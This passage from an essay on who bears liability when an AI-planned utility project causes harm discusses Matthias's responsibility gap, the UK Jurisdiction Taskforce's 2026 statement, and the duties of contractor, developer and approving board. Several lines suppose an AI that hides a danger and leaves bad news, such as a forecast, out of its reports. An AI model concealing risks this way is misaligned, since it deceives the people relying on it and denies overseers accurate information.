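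The utility chose to carry out the project, expected to benefit, and runs the pipes under the street. These are better reasons to make it answer to the baker than its consent, and they would be just as good if its own staff had done the work without asking anyone's permission. Similarly, a homeowner who hired a known drunk to cut down the dead tree should help pay for the stranger's car because that choice was reckless, and the permission itself adds very little to that reason.

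Some legal duties stay with a person even when they give the work to someone else. A hospital, for instance, may be liable for poor treatment by an outside clinic to which it sent a patient. If the utility owes its customers a duty of this kind, it must compensate them when the contractor fails, and can then try to recover the money from the contractor.

### Where the AI's share goes

Faden and Beauchamp's idea of shared responsibility assumes that whoever carries out the work can bear part of that responsibility. A surgeon can apologize, pay damages or lose a license. The AI that planned the rebuild may not be able to do any of these things in a way that matters. If it can't, nobody will bear its share unless a person or company does.

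Andreas Matthias described this problem in 2004, in *The Responsibility Gap*. We usually hold the maker or operator of a machine responsible for what it does because they can predict and control it. But a machine that learns can behave in ways neither of them chose or could have predicted. Matthias argued that it would then be unfair to blame them, and that there may be nobody else to blame.

The argument is more convincing about blame than about cost. When a vibration that nobody could have predicted cracks the main, nobody is to blame, just as nobody would be if an earthquake had cracked it. The utility still needs to know who will pay for the repair, but a law or contract can settle that without finding anyone at fault. The gap is more disturbing when the AI hides a danger, because we would blame an employee who did this, but here there seems to have been a deception that no person committed.

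In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which clarifies how the law applies to new technology, published a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* examines how existing law would deal with such cases, including harm that nobody intended. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, the draft defined AI by its autonomy, meaning that its output is unpredictable, its reasoning is opaque, and its users have limited control over it. These are much the same features that worried Matthias.

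The UKJT's draft started from the position that an AI is not a legal person, so nobody can hold the AI itself liable (Pinsent Masons, 2026). This also makes it hard to treat the AI like an employee, because an employer's liability normally depends on another person having committed a wrong. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the Taskforce's conclusion that contract, negligence and product liability law can largely deal with these harms without special rules for AI. The statement doesn't bind courts.

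Negligence law generally requires that a reasonable person could have foreseen some harm of the relevant kind. When nobody could have, the law may be clear that the utility has to pay for its own main. That settles who bears the loss, but it doesn't help whoever suffered it.

The AI's developer is often the hardest party to hold liable. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026), the Taskforce found that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. A company with millions of users can't anticipate the effects of every water main its model helps plan. But it may know that the model sometimes leaves bad news out of reports. If it sells the model for planning public works without telling buyers about that defect, the omission of the forecast is a foreseeable result, and the company should share the cost with the contractor.

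The operator, here the contractor, is usually the best party to hold responsible first. It chose to use the AI, it is paid for the results, and it can test the AI's earlier forecasts and insure against the remaining failures. If the developer was at fault, the contractor can also find that out and recover some of the money much more easily than the utility can. An exception is a loss whose risk the board knowingly accepted, such as damage to the pipes, which had a 5 percent chance of happening.

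The approver should answer for how it made its decision. A board that never asked about alternatives, or approved the plan because the meeting was running late, is at fault even if it couldn't have understood the steps. A board can also be at fault for turning down AI. Legal IT Insider reports that professionals may be liable for negligently using AI, and also for not using it when a competent colleague would have. If the board rejects a safer plan merely because it is hard to understand, and the old controls then fail, the customers could fairly say that the board's reason was inadequate.

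But the board shouldn't take on the AI's whole share of the responsibility simply because its members gave the final approval. If it did, a contractor could escape responsibility for its AI's mistakes by getting a signature, and would have less reason to look for those mistakes beforehand. It would also have reason to seek approval from people who were unlikely to object.
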